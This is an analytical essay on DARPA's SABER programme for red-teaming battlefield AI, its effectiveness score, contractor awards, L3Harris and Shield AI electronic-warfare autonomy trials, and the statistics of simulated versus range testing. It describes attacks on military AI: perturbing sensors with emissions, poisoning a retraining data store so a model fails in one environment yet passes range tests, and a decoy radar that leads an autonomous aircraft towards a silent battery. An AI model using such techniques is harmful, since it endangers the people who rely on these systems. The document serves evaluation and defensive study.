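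An EW team could, for example, direct emissions at a sensor to perturb its output and mislead the model that processes it. Ordinary jamming that bypasses the AI and direct interference with the steering are out of scope. Electronic warfare also helps explain why the drones have AI, since their developers want them to complete a mission after an enemy has jammed the link to the operator.

SABER's results will therefore be weak evidence of how easily an attacker can fool a signal classifier or a radio that chooses its own frequencies. Bastian argues that methods that work on both types of vehicle should apply to new battlefield systems, because the two differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement. Two examples give that claim little support, and neither type of vehicle depends mainly on radio signals.

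DARPA's description of earlier research as an upper bound on how effective attacks can be may also not hold when attackers combine methods, though it may hold for a single perturbation aimed at a single model. In SIGNAL Media's interview *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that testers have focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and training pipeline around it. An attacker who exploits several of these together could do more damage than any laboratory attack on the model alone.

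The call for proposals gives an example of an attack that range tests could miss. An intruder gets into the data store used for retraining and poisons it so that the model does badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges.

The red team gets no passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance. DARPA told bidders that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box down to "hidden-box", which seems to mean none. If DARPA publishes that comparison, it will show how well secrecy protects a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues could measure this only on a small image classifier.

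#### How SABER keeps score

Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. Bastian's slides define the team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

For the ground vehicle, $P$ is its average speed under attack divided by its average speed without one. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and set how much each part matters. The aim is to raise $R$ above the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

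Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 6 metres per second, so $P=0.6$, with $T=0.8$ and $C=0.7$. The weighted sum is 0.7 and $R$ is about 1.43. A 40 per cent improvement in $R$ requires the sum to fall to 0.5, which the team could achieve with $T=0.5$ and $C=0.4$ while the vehicle still drove at 6 metres per second. $R$ can therefore rise solely because attacks have become quicker and cheaper. This matters to a defender, because a cheap attack is more likely, but a reader who wants to know how much the vehicle slows down needs $P$ by itself.

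For the drones, the slides divide the mission failure rate under attack by the normal success rate. As written, this reverses the score, because more failures would raise $P$ and lower $R$. Bastian presumably means the success rate under attack.

The scores will also mix several causes of improvement. The red team learns about its target from one experiment to the next, so it may do better in month nine partly through practice. The ground vehicle's developers also plan to run it in increasingly difficult surroundings. To isolate the value of the new tools, DARPA would need a second red team with equal practice but only the old tools.

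#### Contracts and results

BAE Systems won a $3,888,370 SABER contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's copy of the official notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The company will develop physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and EW techniques for the assessments, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin has a $4.7 million contract, according to the same publication's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests.

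DARPA told bidders that SABER is "not interested in defense", although headlines have presented it as a way to defend military AI. The red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers, but making the vehicles more robust is not part of the programme.

A brief web search found no published results. SIGNAL Media gives the schedule as four months of preparation, nine months for each exercise and a short final stage. If that schedule began with the February awards, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026, and the baseline and second experiments should have happened by the end of August. The lack of published results doesn't mean much, because the programme is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

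### L3Harris and Shield AI, from simulation to flight

Two American companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, took an EW system from simulation to flight in 2026. L3Harris's DiSCO system combines radio measurements from several aircraft into one picture of the spectrum. Shield AI's Hivemind software flies uncrewed aircraft.

In March, L3Harris (2026) announced that the two systems had worked together in a real-time hardware-in-the-loop simulation in February. DiSCO gathered data from several uncrewed aircraft on radio threats, and an aircraft under Hivemind's control used the result to find safe areas and manoeuvre. The test also included Green Wolf, an uncrewed L3Harris vehicle that can detect and jam radio signals. Taylor (2026), in *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI*, adds that all the elements operated in a simulated mission environment.

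In April, L3Harris (2026) reported on a separate US Army experiment with Deceptor, a small EW payload, on several drones. The drones located radio threats, combined their data through DiSCO and jammed the threats. The company didn't name Shield AI as a participant, so the experiment tested some of the same equipment but wasn't an intermediate step for the combined system.

L3Harris (2026) announced that Green Wolf had flown on a live test range in July with Hivemind on board. Several aircraft carrying Deceptor sensed and characterised "unknown threats" and shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind then sent the aircraft that followed through a safe zone without human help.

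It was sensible to run the simulation first, because it can expose incompatible software before anyone risks an aircraft. The flight then added real antennas, movement and radio links. But the companies published no performance figures for either stage, such as the number of runs, the share of threats the system found or the number of aircraft it sent the wrong way, so outsiders can't tell how well the simulation predicted the flight. If the flight counts as one successful run, the formula for clean records rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

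The announcements also don't mention anyone attacking the models. Detecting and avoiding the threats in the scenario is different from facing an opponent who tries to exploit how the system does this. L3Harris doesn't say whether the threats were unknown in position or in type. If their types were missing from the training data, the flight included something like an open-set test, though without published error rates.

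A red team could attack this arrangement without computing any perturbation. It could place a decoy that imitates a missile radar in the safe zone and keep a real battery silent on the other route. If Hivemind avoided the decoy, it would send the aircraft towards the battery. The team could then measure how many more aircraft came within the battery's range than in the same scenario without the decoy. It could run this test thousands of times in the February simulator and then repeat a few of the worst cases in flight.

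### Simulation or open air

Simulated runs are cheaper, more private and easier to repeat than trials on an open-air range. They can also include threats that no range has, such as 50 jammers working together or a radar an enemy has just built. Open-air trials include effects missing from the simulator and test the whole system at once, including its operators.

The difference in cost produces a large difference in sample size. Each SABER experiment lasts at least seven days. If a range completes ten independent runs a day, a week of 70 runs without a failure puts the failure rate below 4.2 per cent. A simulator might complete 10,000 runs in the same week, and if none failed, the rate would be below 0.03 per cent.

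That second figure applies to the simulated equipment. To say something about the real equipment, the team also has to know how often the simulation misses a failure:

$$\text{real failure rate} \le \text{simulated failure rate} + \text{rate of real failures that the simulation misses}.$$

Suppose the team picks 40 of its simulated scenarios at random, flies them, and sees no failures. The rate of failures missed by the simulator could still be as high as 7.2 per cent, so the upper limit on the real equipment's failure rate is also a little over 7 per cent. The 40 flights alone would have given almost the same limit, so the 10,000 simulated runs add almost nothing unless the team has other reasons to trust the simulator, such as measurements of its separate parts.

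The simulation is more useful for choosing which 40 conditions to fly. If a simulated opponent has searched for the conditions in which the classifier does worst, 40 failure-free flights in those conditions are better evidence that the classifier will work against a real opponent than 40 in random ones. But the simulation can't reveal a weakness caused by something it leaves out, so a careful team would keep perhaps ten of the flights for conditions that the simulation rates as easy.

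Secrecy sometimes forces testers to rely on simulation. An outsider who records a jammer's signal on an open range, together with the response of the radio under test, can use the recordings to train a substitute model. The National Academies committee suggests that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, presumably kept unused until a war. Testing such a model in the open would make it less of a surprise. A shielded chamber keeps the signals in, but it has no room for aircraft flying kilometres apart, so most of the evidence about a reserve model's performance would have to come from simulation.

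Even a long service record is hard to interpret. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* finds that ordinary AI malfunctions are difficult to distinguish from deliberate attacks, which could lead states to miscalculate. A classifier's record may therefore include attacks that nobody recognised, as well as ordinary errors that its operators blamed on an enemy. RAND recommends a review after every significant incident.

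Such a review of an EW receiver depends on having the original signal. Engineers can replay the recorded I/Q samples in a simulator and remove one emitter's signal at a time, as far as they can separate the signals, until the error disappears. At 100 million samples a second and four bytes a sample, a recording takes up about 1.4 terabytes an hour. A small aircraft might keep only the last few minutes, which helps only if someone notices the error before the receiver overwrites that part of the recording.
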